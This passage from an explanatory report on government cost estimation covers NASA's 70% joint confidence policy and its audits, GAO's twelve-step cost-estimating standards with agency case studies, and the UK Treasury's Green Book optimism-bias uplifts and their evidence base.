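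|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 22 months | No | 11 months | 35 months | $325m | Both |
| 2 | 24 months | 24 + 6 months | Yes | 11 months | 41 months | $365m | Schedule only |
| 3 | 24 months | 27 + 6 months | Yes | 11 months | 44 months | $380m | Neither |

If 7,000 of 10,000 simulation runs meet both the cost and schedule targets, the joint confidence level is 70%. Many pairs of targets can have the same level because a later date can make up for a tighter budget, so NASA has to choose among them.

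The network matters because parallel tasks make a project finish later than you would expect from looking at each task separately. If the body and the instrument each have an even chance of being ready by month 25, and their delays are unrelated, there is a one in four chance that both will be ready by then. A planner who added up the typical durations would miss this.

A joint target is harder to meet than a cost target alone because it requires meeting the schedule too. If a project has an 80% chance of meeting its cost target and an independent 80% chance of meeting its schedule, its chance of meeting both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. For a 70% chance of meeting both, it would need about an 84% chance of meeting each.

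Cost and schedule are linked, since a late project pays its staff for longer. In *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, Prince (2019) reports a correlation of 0.69 between cost growth and schedule growth on past NASA missions. With that correlation and bell-shaped distributions, an 80% chance of meeting each target would give about a 71% chance of meeting both. The chance of meeting both can't be higher than the chance of meeting either one, so a project with 70% joint confidence should have at least a 70% chance of staying within its planned cost.

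### What the auditors found in the models

By September 2015 NASA had completed joint analyses for 22 projects with a combined cost of more than $49bn. The NASA Office of Inspector General examined nine of the analyses closely and found significant weaknesses in the inputs to five.

The clearest omission was in the analysis for OCO-2, a carbon dioxide satellite that NASA was building to replace one destroyed when a Taurus XL rocket failed in 2009. NASA planned to launch the replacement on another Taurus XL, but the first joint analysis left out launch vehicle risks. In March 2011 a Taurus XL failed again, with a different satellite on board. NASA switched OCO-2 to another rocket, and its expected life-cycle cost rose from $349.9m to $467.7m. There was a similar omission about the silos for Sentinel.

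Other teams listed their risks but misjudged their size. On an upgrade to NASA's ground stations for communicating with spacecraft, the team based its uncertainty ranges on the contractor's early productivity, which then fell. The project overran by $345.7m and 27 months. On ICESat-2, which measures ice sheets with a laser, the team took its ranges from interviews with staff, few of whom understood what uncertainty meant in the model. Reviewers had supplied records of overruns on similar projects, but the team chose not to rely on them. NASA later raised the development budget by 37%.

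Members of the team for LADEE, a small lunar orbiter, overestimated their chances of success and reported too few risks. An outside estimate that drew on earlier missions added $27m and eight months. The analysis for the Webb telescope used a schedule that was too coarse. It contained 46 tasks lasting from 500 to more than 1,000 days, and the chain of tasks that set the finishing date consisted of six support activities of 2,238 days each. An analyst can't sensibly attach a specific technical risk to a six-year block of general support.

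Managers on several projects also worked backwards, setting the confidence level to match the estimate they already had instead of calculating the budget needed for 70% confidence. An independent board reviews each model, but the auditors found that technical members of one board spent a couple of hours on the review, while those on another spent several days. The software kept no record of changes to the inputs, so a team could lower a risk in the model until the result fitted the expected budget without the board knowing. The auditors recommended logging changes, but NASA did not agree and offered other checks on the data instead.

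The main difference from the Pentagon's system is that the people who want to build the spacecraft also build the model, and outsiders review it. A joint confidence level is therefore the project's own estimate with probabilities attached. The auditors judged that the process helped significantly with only three of 14 common causes of overruns at NASA, and somewhat with another six.

### Two baselines, two verdicts

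In the decade before the joint rule, 17 of 20 NASA projects costing more than $250m exceeded their budgets, and average cost growth was 53%. Of the ten projects with a joint analysis that had launched by August 2015, five were over budget, one was on budget and four were under. Only two of the overruns were larger than 10%.

The auditors called this a marked improvement, but the comparison favours the policy. For three of the ten projects, NASA measured growth from a revised baseline, set after the project was in trouble. On that measure, the cost of the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, grew by 3%, but its development cost grew by 83% from its 2006 baseline of $969m. Most of the others were fairly small and simple missions. MAVEN, a Mars orbiter, came in 17% under its baseline, and its managers credited mature technology, stable leadership and an early understanding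 of the risks, rather than the joint analysis.

Prince, who managed a cost office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, made a more even comparison. He measured how much development costs grew from the estimate at preliminary design for 13 missions with a joint analysis and 25 without. Costs grew by an average of 28.0% with the analysis and 27.5% without it, and schedules slipped by 29.1% and 27.7%, respectively.

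On that evidence, the policy had not improved the estimates. But Prince also looked at figures from NASA's science directorate, which measure growth from the agency's commitment. That growth averaged only 4.5% across 13 recent missions. Including two more missions, one of them the Mars Science Laboratory, raised the average to 11.6%.

The two results are compatible because they start from different baselines. The estimate at preliminary design belongs to the project. NASA sets its commitment later, after the joint analysis, and includes reserves for both the project and headquarters. In another of Prince's tables, the commitment was on average 27% above the estimate from an earlier review of requirements, and the outturn was 3% below the commitment. On the Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, four satellites that study the Earth's magnetic field, cost grew 46% from the design estimate but 2%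 from the commitment. (The two sets of records also cover different costs, since Prince left out launch vehicles, so reserves may not explain the whole gap.)

Most likely, project teams' estimates stayed as low as before and NASA added a larger allowance on top of them. If so, the policy works much like an uplift. It gives Congress a more realistic figure, but it has not made engineers better at estimating or spacecraft cheaper.

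Prince's sample was in any case too small, and its missions too varied, to show whether the policy reduced cost growth. The standard deviation of cost growth was 34.8 percentage points with the policy and 42.7 without it. These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect that runs from a cut of about 27 points to a rise of about 28. A comparison of this size would detect a halving of average growth only about a quarter of the time, and a fall to zero about six times in ten.

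More missions have launched since Prince's study, so a new study could improve on it, but the new data may be less detailed. Prince used a NASA database to which projects report costs at each milestone. NASA's *Policy Documents, Decision Memos, and Corrective Action Plans* says the agency let projects store milestone data instead of full reports in fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

### Does 70% mean 70%?

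If the 70% levels are accurate, somewhat fewer than 30% of missions should exceed their cost commitment, because some of the 30% that miss either their cost or schedule commitment will launch late but stay within budget.

About half of the missions with a joint analysis exceeded their commitments. In one of Prince's tables six of 13 missions did so, in another eight of 15, and in the 2015 audit five of ten. The three counts share most of their missions, so they are not independent evidence. The eight of 15 include the Mars Science Laboratory, which had its joint analysis only after it had overrun. Without it, the count is seven of 14. Both of Prince's tables also include two missions that he classes elsewhere as having had no joint analysis. Removing them changes the first count to five of 11, still close to half.

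With so few missions, bad luck could explain the gap. If each mission had a 30% chance of overrunning, six or more of 13 would overrun about 17% of the time. Some overruns were also tiny. But the lists leave out ICESat-2 and Webb, which both had poor records, so the true performance was probably worse than the tables show. NASA's 70% commitments seem to have had closer to a 50% chance of holding on cost, which is still far better than the 20% level at which Bitten and Hunt place the old budgets.

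### Orion and the programmes that stand alone

GAO found that only three of NASA's 18 major projects in development reported cost overruns in the year to early 2026, totalling $501m, and two reported delays of one month each. The portfolio's cumulative overrun rose from $4.4bn in the 2025 assessment to nearly $4.7bn. But NASA was reviewing the cost and schedule of five of the six projects in Artemis, its Moon programme, and had not yet produced new estimates for them.

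Orion accounts for almost three-quarters of the cumulative overrun. NASA completed its joint analysis in 2015 and set a launch date of April 2023. The capsule flew its baseline mission three years late, with an overrun of about $3.5bn on a development baseline of $6.8bn, or 51%. Now that Orion has flown, GAO will remove it and its overrun from the portfolio, so next year's total should be much lower even if no other project improves.

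Orion's size largely explains why the reserves could not absorb this. The ten missions that had launched by the time of the 2015 audit had a combined development baseline of $6.4bn, less than Orion's alone. Half of them overran, but savings on the others left the group about $45m under its combined baseline. Headquarters can manage a portfolio like that with modest reserves, but small savings across other missions are not enough to cover $3.5bn.

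A programme with only one project has no other projects to borrow funds from, and the law also limits transfers between appropriations. The NASA Office of Inspector General notes that NASA may move up to 5% of one appropriation into another, provided the transfer increases the receiving appropriation by no more than 10%.

The 70% level may not be the cheapest choice for such programmes. Bitten and Hunt simulated a single flagship mission with $3.5bn of development work and a cap on annual spending. Its average final cost was $4.65bn with a budget at the 50% level and $4.96bn at the 70% level. Their model assumes that the mission spends at least its whole budget, so a larger budget raises the cost whenever things go well. They concluded that budgeting at 50% or less might be more cost-effective for a flagship, although it would breach the legal limits on cost growth more often. If NASA did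 this, its most expensive projects would have at least an even chance of exceeding their budgets.

The scope of the estimate for such a programme is also harder to define. A science satellite has a planned end, but NASA intends to keep flying and upgrading its large rockets and capsules indefinitely. Revision F lets some of these programmes commit to the cost of reaching an initial capability instead of a life-cycle cost. GAO had to press NASA to set separate baselines for major upgrades.

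A single programme cannot show whether its 70% confidence level was accurate. Across dozens of science missions, NASA can check whether about 30% miss their cost or schedule targets. Orion provides only one result, which could follow from either an accurate forecast or a very inaccurate one.

The Artemis programme adds a further problem, because a Moon landing needs a rocket, a capsule and a lander all at once. If each had an independent 70% chance of meeting its targets, the chance that all three would do so is 34%. In December 2019 GAO recommended that NASA estimate the life-cycle cost of the first landing mission as a whole, but NASA had not done so by May 2026.

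## The Government Accountability Office's standards for cost estimates

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examines how an agency made its cost estimate and grades the work against a published list of good practices. It normally doesn't produce a second figure, as the Pentagon's independent estimators do, or attach probabilities to the estimate, as NASA's project teams do with their own. It sometimes concludes that a figure is too low, as it did in 2017 with the Navy's $11.4bn budget for an aircraft carrier, but it leaves the agency to produce a better estimate.

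GAO's auditors have little stake in whether a programme goes ahead, and the only political appointee at the office is its head, who serves a 15-year term.

### Twelve steps and four qualities

GAO began work on its standards in 2005 and published the first full edition in 2009. The current edition, the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), divides estimating into twelve steps. A team (1) defines the estimate's purpose, (2) plans the work, (3) describes the programme, (4) breaks it into parts, (5) records its assumptions and (6) collects data from earlier programmes. It then (7) calculates a single figure and compares it with an independent one, (8) tests how far the figure depends on each assumption and (9) analyses the risks. It (10) documents the estimate, (11) presents it to management for approval and (12) updates it as actual costs come in. Teams can repeat or overlap the steps.

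GAO derives 18 best practices from these steps and groups them under four qualities. *GAO Cost Guide and 10 Years of Cost Estimate Assessments* (Wilder and Leotta, 2024) gives the average score out of five for each quality in GAO's audits from 2014 to 2023.

| Quality | What auditors look for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | All life-cycle costs; a complete and technically reasonable description of the programme; a breakdown of the work that omits nothing and counts nothing twice; a record of assumptions | 3.5 |
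| Well documented | Sources and methods for each cost; enough detail for an outside analyst to repeat the estimate; figures that match the programme description; evidence of management approval | 3.1 |
| Accurate | The best method the data allow for each part; correct adjustment for inflation; few mistakes; regular updates; explanations of gaps between planned and actual costs; a basis in the costs of comparable programmes | 3.0 |
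| Credible | A sensitivity analysis; a risk and uncertainty analysis; cross-checks of major costs by another method; comparison with an independent cost estimate | 2.3 |

Auditors call a cost estimate "accurate" if the team used sound data and methods, because they cannot yet compare it with the final cost. Only one of the six practices listed under accuracy concerns the record of comparable programmes, which an outside view depends on.

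GAO firmly advises against removing the effects of redesigns, delays and budget cuts from old cost data. Estimators are often tempted to do so on the grounds that the new programme will avoid them, but the experts GAO consulted say that most complex systems run into problems of some kind. CAPE, by contrast, has based its assumptions on past programmes that went well.

### Sensitivity, risk and a second figure

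The practices under "credible" test whether the estimate might be wrong. One of them, sensitivity analysis, changes one assumption at a time. Suppose a software project is estimated at $100m, including $50m for programmers and $20m for cloud computing. If the programming takes 40% longer, the total rises to $120m. If cloud prices rise by half, it rises to $110m. The team learns that the programming assumption matters more, but not how likely either change is.

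A risk and uncertainty analysis also includes probabilities, usually through a simulation like NASA's. GAO's cost standard does not, however, require a joint target for cost and schedule. Both analyses go out of date as a design develops. When the Navy budgeted for a dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, its latest risk analysis was from January 2019, when the design was about 15% complete. The project's estimated cost quadrupled in two and a half years.

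In a cross-check, the team re-estimates its largest costs using a second method. In an independent cost estimate, outside estimators use a second method to estimate the cost of the whole programme, and they and the programme office then have to explain the difference between their totals. GAO says independent estimates tend to be higher than the programme office's because they usually allow properly for risk and the estimators are under less pressure from the organisation.

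A review starts from the sponsor's own spreadsheet. The reviewer may find a missing cost or an unsupported wage rate, but keeps the sponsor's method and does not produce a second total. A GAO audit is a review of this kind, and it rates an agency higher if the agency has obtained an independent estimate. *Behind the Scenes* (Leotta, 2025) describes a plant for handling spent fuel from naval reactors. The plant's cost had risen by more than $2bn, and its managers had revised the baseline three times. For the third revision, they had neither an independent estimate nor a sensitivity analysis.

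### From documents to a score

The auditors ask the agency for the programme description, the working cost model and the evidence behind it, and any independent estimate. They interview the estimators, then send the agency a draft of their findings. The auditors can change the scores if officials produce more documents or clear up a misunderstanding.

Each practice gets a score from 1 to 5, depending on how much of the criterion the agency's evidence satisfies:

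- 1, not met: none of it
- 2, minimally met: a small portion
- 3, partially met: about half
- 4, substantially met: a large portion
- 5, fully met: all of it

The score for each quality is the average of its practices' scores. In an example from Wilder and Leotta, an estimate scores 4, 3, 5 and 2 on the four practices under "comprehensive", for an average of 3.5, which counts as substantially met. GAO calls an estimate reliable only if it substantially or fully meets all four qualities, so excellent documentation cannot make up for a missing risk analysis.

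Within a quality, though, strong practices can make up for weak ones. An estimate with no independent comparison would score 1 on that practice, but if it scored 5, 5 and 4 on the other three under "credible", its average would be 3.75 and GAO could still rate it reliable. Likewise, a team could ignore the record of comparable programmes and still meet the standard for "accurate".

GAO rated only six of the 88 estimates it assessed in full from 2014 to 2023 as reliable. Another 18 failed on only one quality, which in 15 cases was credibility. These figures probably make federal estimating look worse than it is, because Congress requests most of the audits and often picks programmes that are already risky or in trouble. But the low scores for credibility suggest that agencies are better at assembling an estimate than at testing it.

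### The Census Bureau's data programme

In April 2024 GAO published *IT Modernization*, an audit of a Census Bureau programme to modernise the systems through which the public gets census data. The bureau's most recent estimate of the programme's cost is $753m for 2020 to 2030. The audit rated the bureau's September 2022 cost estimate unreliable.

| Quality | Score | Main defects |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Partially met | No specific technical solution; a standard breakdown of the work that nobody had adapted to the programme |
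| Well documented | Substantially met | Too little detail about the past contracts behind some of the costs |
| Accurate | Substantially met | Heavy reliance on expert opinion; no detailed tracking of actual costs against the estimate |
| Credible | Partially met | Sensitivity analysis documented for cloud costs only; risk analysis missing for some key costs; no cross-checks |

The first defect affects the total most. The bureau had described what the new systems should do but not how they would do it, so its estimators were pricing an incomplete design. They based the cost of bringing data into the new system on the contract for its predecessor, but did not explain how the two jobs compared.

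The bureau did have an independent estimate from an outside group, and cited it and its own quality reviews as cross-checks. GAO did not accept them as substitutes for testing the largest costs by another method. The programme received the top score for risk management. Its staff kept a register of risks, rated the probability and impact of each, and updated the register monthly, but they had not worked out how much risk might add to every important cost.

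The schedule did worse than the cost estimate and failed on all four qualities GAO uses to assess schedules. It ended in January 2024, although the bureau planned to complete four major milestones by 2030. Fewer than 1% of the remaining activities had staff or other resources assigned.

GAO warned that the bureau was basing decisions on data that might be wrong and faced a higher risk of overruns. It did not say what the programme should cost, or whether $753m or any other figure was too low.

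Bureau officials accepted that the estimate needed work. They said they had lost experienced staff in fiscal 2023 and were preparing a plan that would set out a technical solution. The Department of Commerce, which runs the bureau, agreed to GAO's recommendation to make the estimate reliable. By November 2025, a year and a half after the audit, the bureau had supplied a complete technical description, and GAO raised its rating for "comprehensive" to substantially met. GAO still rated "credible" only partially met because the bureau had not shown that it had completed a sensitivity analysis or cross-checked its results, so the estimate still fell short of GAO's standard.

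The Small Business Administration was less receptive. In November 2024 GAO published another audit titled *IT Modernization*, which examined the agency's $19m estimate for a system to certify small businesses for federal contracts. The manager responsible had based the figure on more than ten years' experience with similar projects and had no documents to support it. The estimate left out the government's own costs and the cost of operating the system. GAO found that the estimate did not meet its standard for credibility.

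GAO recommended that the agency require its projects to follow the guide. The agency refused, saying its policy already referred to the guide. GAO replied that the policy only suggested following it. In March 2026 officials said they were updating their guidance. GAO cannot compel an agency to act. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Defense Department has still not carried out many of the hundreds of recommendations it has received on weapons.

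### Do high scores predict small overruns?

No published study seems to have compared GAO's scores with the programmes' eventual overruns. This is a serious gap, since GAO presents the practices as a way to reduce the risk of overruns and has used them to assess 117 programmes in ten years.

There is some reason to expect estimates with low scores to be less accurate. An estimate that leaves out a real cost, as the Small Business Administration's did, will be too low unless another error offsets it. A low score for documentation is weaker evidence of inaccuracy, because an experienced estimator with poor records may still have a good figure, and a number that an auditor cannot trace could be too high or too low.

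The existing audits would make a poor test even if someone collected the final costs. If cost growth varied as widely as it did among Prince's NASA missions, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, a comparison of six reliable estimates with 82 unreliable ones would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 33 points. Using the scores from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail would help. But GAO often audits a programme after its costs have risen, so part of the overrun comes before the score. Agencies also revise their estimates in response to an audit, and an overrun measured from the revised baseline would be weak evidence about the estimate GAO scored.

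An estimate can score well against GAO's best practices and still differ widely from an independent estimate. In 2018 GAO found that the estimate for the B61-12 nuclear bomb substantially met those practices. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, put the cost at $7.6bn, but its own independent cost office put it at about $10bn, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Sees Big Rise in B61 Bomb Cost*. The independent figure was almost a third higher, so at least one estimate was well off. GAO wanted managers to document how they had dealt with the difference, which would help later readers understand the decision but would not show which figure was right.

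### When the outcome is decades away

The best argument for auditing the method is that officials must approve a programme long before they know its cost. NNSA began planning new buildings for processing uranium in Tennessee in 2004 and expects the new plant to be fully operational in 2034. Anyone who waited for the final cost would need 30 years to learn whether the first estimates were accurate.

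Early results can also mislead an auditor into passing an estimate that later proves too low. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) reported that the plant was on schedule and on budget at $6.5bn. GAO (2025) reported that NNSA received approval in December 2024 for a new baseline of $10.35bn, 59% above the earlier figure, with full operation eight years later than planned.

Auditing how an estimate was made can reveal omitted costs and untested assumptions while there is still time to correct them. The same criteria apply to a bomb, a dry dock and a website, whereas an independent estimator needs cost data for each type of project. The audit also shows the agency what to fix. The Census Bureau, for example, had to describe the system it was buying, which it needed to do anyway.

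However, an estimate can be thorough and well documented but still wrong. GAO's *Information Technology* (2026) rated the cost estimate for another Census Bureau programme, a $337m data store, as reliable on all four qualities, but rated the programme's schedule as unreliable on all four. A delay would probably raise the cost. GAO found a similar mismatch at NNSA, where the team for the W80-4 warhead had substantially followed best practices for its preliminary cost estimate but had adopted what GAO called an "unrealistic schedule".

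An independent estimate would not necessarily catch such an error. GAO wants the independent estimators to use the same programme description and ground rules as the programme office, because otherwise nobody could tell why the two totals differed. A mistaken assumption in that description, such as the one about Sentinel's old silos, could therefore affect both estimates. GAO requires the description to be technically reasonable, so an auditor could challenge it, but the auditor would need engineering evidence that the agency's documents may not contain.

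## The UK Green Book's optimism-bias percentages

GAO's auditors look for faults in how an agency made its estimate, whereas HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, assumes that a new estimate is too optimistic and makes departments correct it before anyone has found a fault. For departments with no record of their own past errors, the Treasury publishes a table of percentages to add to their estimates. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald derived these percentages in 2002 from a study of 50 large projects, and some are based on a single project.

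### The adjustment is compulsory, the table is not

The Green Book is the Treasury's manual on appraisal, which means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different options before the government commits money. Departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it too.

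In February, HM Treasury published *The Green Book* (2026), a much shorter edition than the last. Its instructions on optimism bias vary in strength. Officials "must" make explicit adjustments at the start of an appraisal, raising estimated costs and durations and lowering estimated benefits. The adjustment "should" reflect the organisation's average forecast error, the gap between what its past appraisals predicted and what happened. Officials should also look at errors on similar projects, including those of similar public bodies. If the organisation has no such evidence, they "can" use the Treasury's generic percentages. The only later change the UK government lists, in October 2026, concerns discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future.

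If a department's past office buildings cost 12% more than forecast on average, it can add 12% to its forecast for the next one. This follows the rule more closely than adding the generic 24%. Adding nothing would break the rule unless the department had evidence that its forecasts were unbiased.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), the web page that carries the percentages, is firmer and says departments "should" use them if they lack better data. This makes little difference in practice, because a department without better data still has to adjust its estimate and needs a number to do so.

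Departments count the extra money as contingency in their financial plans, but they do not normally give it to the project's managers. HM Treasury tells them to use the figure to judge what reserves they need instead. NASA headquarters similarly holds back part of its projects' funding.

### Fifty projects, unevenly divided

The Treasury's old discount rate of 6% included an unstated allowance for risk. This allowance took no account of how risks differ between projects, and it favoured projects whose costs came late. The Treasury wanted to replace it with explicit percentages based on evidence, and commissioned Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002).

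The review was to cover projects from the previous 20 years that had cost more than £40m at 2001 prices. The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects from departments' main building and equipment programmes, with no more than the ten largest from each department. Mott MacDonald added 20 projects and found enough information on 50 of the 80.

Thirty-nine of those 50 projects were conventional, in which the government paid for construction and kept most of the risk. The other 11 were privately financed, in which a company built or ran something and the government paid for the service over many years. Mott MacDonald first sorted the projects by sector, but prisons and hospitals overran by similar amounts, so it sorted them by type instead.

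| Type | Conventional | Privately financed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 14 | 3 | Woodhill Prison, Heathrow Terminal 4 |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 0 | British Library, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 4 | Newbury bypass, Second Severn Crossing |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 0 | Thames Barrier, Jubilee Line Extension |
| Equipment and development | 1 | 1 | Ship lift at the Faslane naval base |
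| Outsourcing | 1 | 3 | Inland Revenue partnership with the computing firm EDS |

A building or engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or unusually complex or difficult. The judgement can be close. For example, Heathrow's Terminal 4 is classed as standard and Manchester Airport's Terminal 2 as non-standard. For a £100m building, the Treasury's starting adjustment is £24m if the project is standard and £51m if it is non-standard.

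### How Mott MacDonald measured the overruns

Mott MacDonald used "optimism bias" to mean the overrun, as a percentage of the original estimate. The consultants converted costs to the prices of a common year so that inflation would not count as an overrun. They also removed contingency from the original estimates where they could identify it, because officials would use the percentages to allow for the same risks. Sometimes they could not tell whether an estimate included contingency, and if it did, the measured overrun was too small.

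A British department usually writes three business cases for a large project. The strategic outline case argues that something needs doing, the outline business case compares options and picks one, and the full business case comes shortly before the contract. Mott MacDonald measured conventional projects from either of the first two cases and privately financed ones from the third. Measured cost growth depended heavily on the starting point, averaging 38% across the whole sample from the business case but 21% from the award of the contract.

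It may also make the privately financed projects look better than they were. Their average cost overrun was 1%, but Mott MacDonald measured it from a later stage and counted only extra capital payments by the government, as a share of the contract price. The generic percentages for costs therefore come from the conventional projects.

For duration, the consultants compared the planned and actual time from contract award to completion. Delays before the contract do not count, although they can last for years, so a project that started a year late and then took as long as planned would score zero.

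### Sharing out the blame

The researchers used interviews and a good deal of judgement to divide each project's overrun among 21 named causes and a few "other" categories. The largest cause was an inadequate business case, which meant vague requirements or a poorly defined scope. It accounted for 38% of the average cost overrun on conventional projects, or about 18 percentage points of the 47% total. Disputes and claims came next with 12%. These averages exclude projects that finished at or below their estimates.

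This fits the engineers' explanation that overruns come from unfinished design. But Mott MacDonald also reported evidence that, on several occasions, sponsors had tailored the cost to the figure needed for approval instead of estimating it properly. The form had no category for this kind of strategic misrepresentation. An understated cost may have been recorded as an inadequate business case, so the breakdown cannot show how much of the overrun was deliberate.

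The shares still matter in practice because departments use them to lower the percentage as they bring each risk under control.

### An "upper bound" that is really an average

HM Treasury published the resulting ranges in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which Flyvbjerg dates to 2003. The table below compares them with the average overruns that Mott MacDonald recorded on conventional projects.

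| Type | Recorded cost overrun | Treasury range, cost | Recorded duration overrun | Treasury range, duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2–24% | 4% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4–51% | 39% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3–44% | 34% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6–66% | 15% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 214% | 10–200% | 54% | 10–54% |
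| Outsourcing (operating cost) | 41% | 0–41% | None | None |

The Treasury calls the higher figure in each range the upper bound, which is misleading because it is the average historical overrun at the outline business case, and an individual project can exceed it. Mott MacDonald chose the term because it believed that practice had improved, so recent projects with high overruns were doing about as badly as the average project used to. The Treasury warns that proposals at a stage earlier than the outline business case may need a larger adjustment.

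The lower bound is a target for projects with effective risk management by the time the government awards the contract. Mott MacDonald set it by allowing for better practice, so it is partly a judgement about what good managers should achieve. Officials always start from the upper bound.

For costs, the upper bound equals the recorded average in every category except equipment and development. For civil engineering durations, Mott MacDonald recorded a longer average overrun on standard projects (34%) than on non-standard ones (15%), and attributed this to roads being prone to environmental problems. But it recommended upper bounds of 20% for standard projects and 25% for non-standard ones. Improvements in practice could explain why the standard figure is below the recorded average, but not why the non-standard figure is above it.

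### Two calculations

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) shows the first adjustment for an imaginary infrastructure project called Spruce, which has a base estimate of £100m. The project is non-standard civil engineering, so the upper bound is 66%. This adds £66m, making the adjusted cost £166m.

Crossrail roughly illustrates how the 66% uplift would have worked in practice. Its December 2010 budget was £11.8bn without the risk allowance. Adding 66% gives £19.6bn, slightly above the actual cost of £18.9bn. One close match is weak evidence, especially since Crossrail was already past the stage the percentage was meant for.

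Some buildings are partly standard and partly non-standard. If the two parts cannot be physically separated, HM Treasury weights each percentage by that part's share of the capital cost. In its example, 30% of the building is non-standard and 70% is standard:

- non-standard part: 30% × 51% = 15.3%
- standard part: 70% × 24% = 16.8%
- whole building: 15.3% + 16.8% = 32.1%

A £100m building of this kind would therefore start at £132.1m. The same method gives 14.5% for duration.

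The example does not fit the Treasury's rule. The guidance allows the blended rate only when the smaller part makes up more than 35% of the project. Otherwise, officials are supposed to classify the project by its dominant type. So a building that is 30% non-standard counts as standard and gets a 24% uplift, while one that is 36% non-standard gets nearly 34%. A sponsor just above the threshold could cut the uplift by almost ten percentage points by describing a few more rooms as standard.

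### How good is the evidence?

Some of the most consequential categories have very small samples. Mott MacDonald describes the 200% figure for equipment and development as "greatly affected by a single project", but its list contains only one conventional project of that type, the ship lift at the Faslane naval base. The category also covers software, so a department with no record of its own would start from 200% for a new computer system on the basis of that one lift. Mott MacDonald considered the figure in line with its wider experience. But it had also noticed that sponsors tended to abandon such projects when the overrun reached 150%, which makes 200% an odd forecast for a project that they finish. It warned against applying the guidance directly to projects with a large element of research.

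The 44% for standard civil engineering comes from three roads, and one major environmental problem strongly influenced it. The 41% for outsourcing comes from one contract. The figures for standard buildings and non-standard civil engineering come from 14 and 13 conventional projects respectively, which are still small samples for something as variable as construction costs.

Larger studies available at the time found lower overruns. The Treasury's procurement unit had data on 807 projects, worth £10.9m on average, whose costs had grown by 12% from approval in 1994–95. In 1990–91 the figure was 38%. If overruns really had fallen that fast, Mott MacDonald's 20-year average was already out of date when it was calculated. Another Treasury dataset, of 283 projects worth at least £10m, had an average overrun of 19%.

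Project size may explain part of the difference. Another study, of projects costing more than £100m on average, found an overrun of 37%, almost the same as Mott MacDonald's 38%. Mott MacDonald found no link between size and overrun, but all its projects were meant to be large. Its percentages may be about right for big projects and too high for small ones, and the Treasury's table does not distinguish between them.

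The projects also varied widely around these averages. Across Mott MacDonald's whole sample, the mean cost overrun was 38% but the median was only 19%, which suggests a long upper tail. The light rail projects in the sample overran by 159% on average. Rail projects count as non-standard civil engineering, so a new light rail line estimated at £100m would start with a 66% uplift, to £166m. Applying the average overrun for light rail would give £259m.

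Mott MacDonald gave one average for each project type and no measure of spread. A department therefore can't tell whether adding 66% takes its estimate to the P80, though the long tail of overruns means it is probably above the P50. The 2026 manual suggests that officials may also use a P90. They would find it by ranking comparable projects from lowest to highest cost and taking the one 90% of the way up the list, but users of the generic table don't have the data to do this.

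The table has no percentages for benefits. Many of the business cases that Mott MacDonald examined did not state the expected benefits, and few projects had a review after completion. Mott MacDonald recorded an average benefits shortfall of 2% on conventional projects, but considered the evidence too weak to support a recommendation. It had the same difficulty with running costs, except on outsourcing projects. The 2026 edition nevertheless requires departments to adjust benefits as well as costs, so a department without its own evidence must adjust benefits without a default figure.

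The supplementary guidance advises such departments to work out how far benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. In another of HM Treasury's 2026 examples, a project has benefits of £3.54m and costs of £2.96m, so it would break even if benefits were 16% lower. This calculation doesn't show a minister how large a shortfall to expect.

### Why keep a simple default?

The Treasury explains the table only briefly, in supplementary guidance that calls it "a first starting point and reasonable benchmark" for officials who lack anything better. Without the table, a department with no data could add a token 5% and claim to have complied. The published figures also take only a minute to apply, and anyone can check whether an official has used them.

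Mott MacDonald gave a fuller defence of the high starting values. To prevent large overruns, it prudently relied on its own results instead of the lower ones from other studies, and expected sponsors to earn a reduction by demonstrating good management. The percentages are therefore partly an incentive, which answers some of the criticism of the small samples, since an incentive does not have to be an exact forecast. But too high a figure can make a worthwhile project look like a loss. This would happen to a non-standard engineering project with a base estimate of £100m, a true cost of £130m and benefits worth £150m if a 66% uplift raised its estimate to £166m.

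The other defence is that the table was a stopgap. HM Treasury encouraged departments to collect data on their own errors and to use the best available figures "in the meantime". Mott MacDonald had found project records disorganised and recommended audits at completion, one year later and five years later. Some departments produced their own guidance, including the Department for Transport, which has its own percentages. But the Treasury lists no update to the generic table since it posted the guidance online in April 2013, and the June 2026 example still refers officials to it.

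The rules give some departments little reason to replace the generic figure. A department that suspects its own overruns are worse than that figure would have to add a larger uplift if it measured them. As long as it has no record of its overruns, it can keep using an average from projects finished before 2002.

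## Reducing the uplift by showing that risks are managed

HM Treasury lets a sponsor lower the uplift from its upper bound by showing that the project has dealt with the causes of past overruns. A specialist hospital with a base estimate of £100m begins with an allowance of £51m, which should ideally fall to £4m by the time the government awards the contract. Most of the evidence for that reduction comes from the sponsor, who wants the project to go ahead.

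### Weights and mitigation factors

HM Treasury calls the causes of past overruns contributory factors. Examples are unclear requirements, an inexperienced contractor and a badly surveyed site. Each factor's weight is the share of the average overrun that Mott MacDonald attributed to it, and the weights for each project type add up to about 100%. The sponsor gives each cause a mitigation factor between 0 (the project has done nothing about it) and 1 (the project has fully dealt with it).

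Remaining uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of weight × mitigation factor)

The weights are shares of the uplift, not percentage points of cost. If the sponsor has half dealt with a cause that has a weight of 10%, the uplift shrinks by a twentieth, from 51% to about 48%.

### The Treasury's hospital

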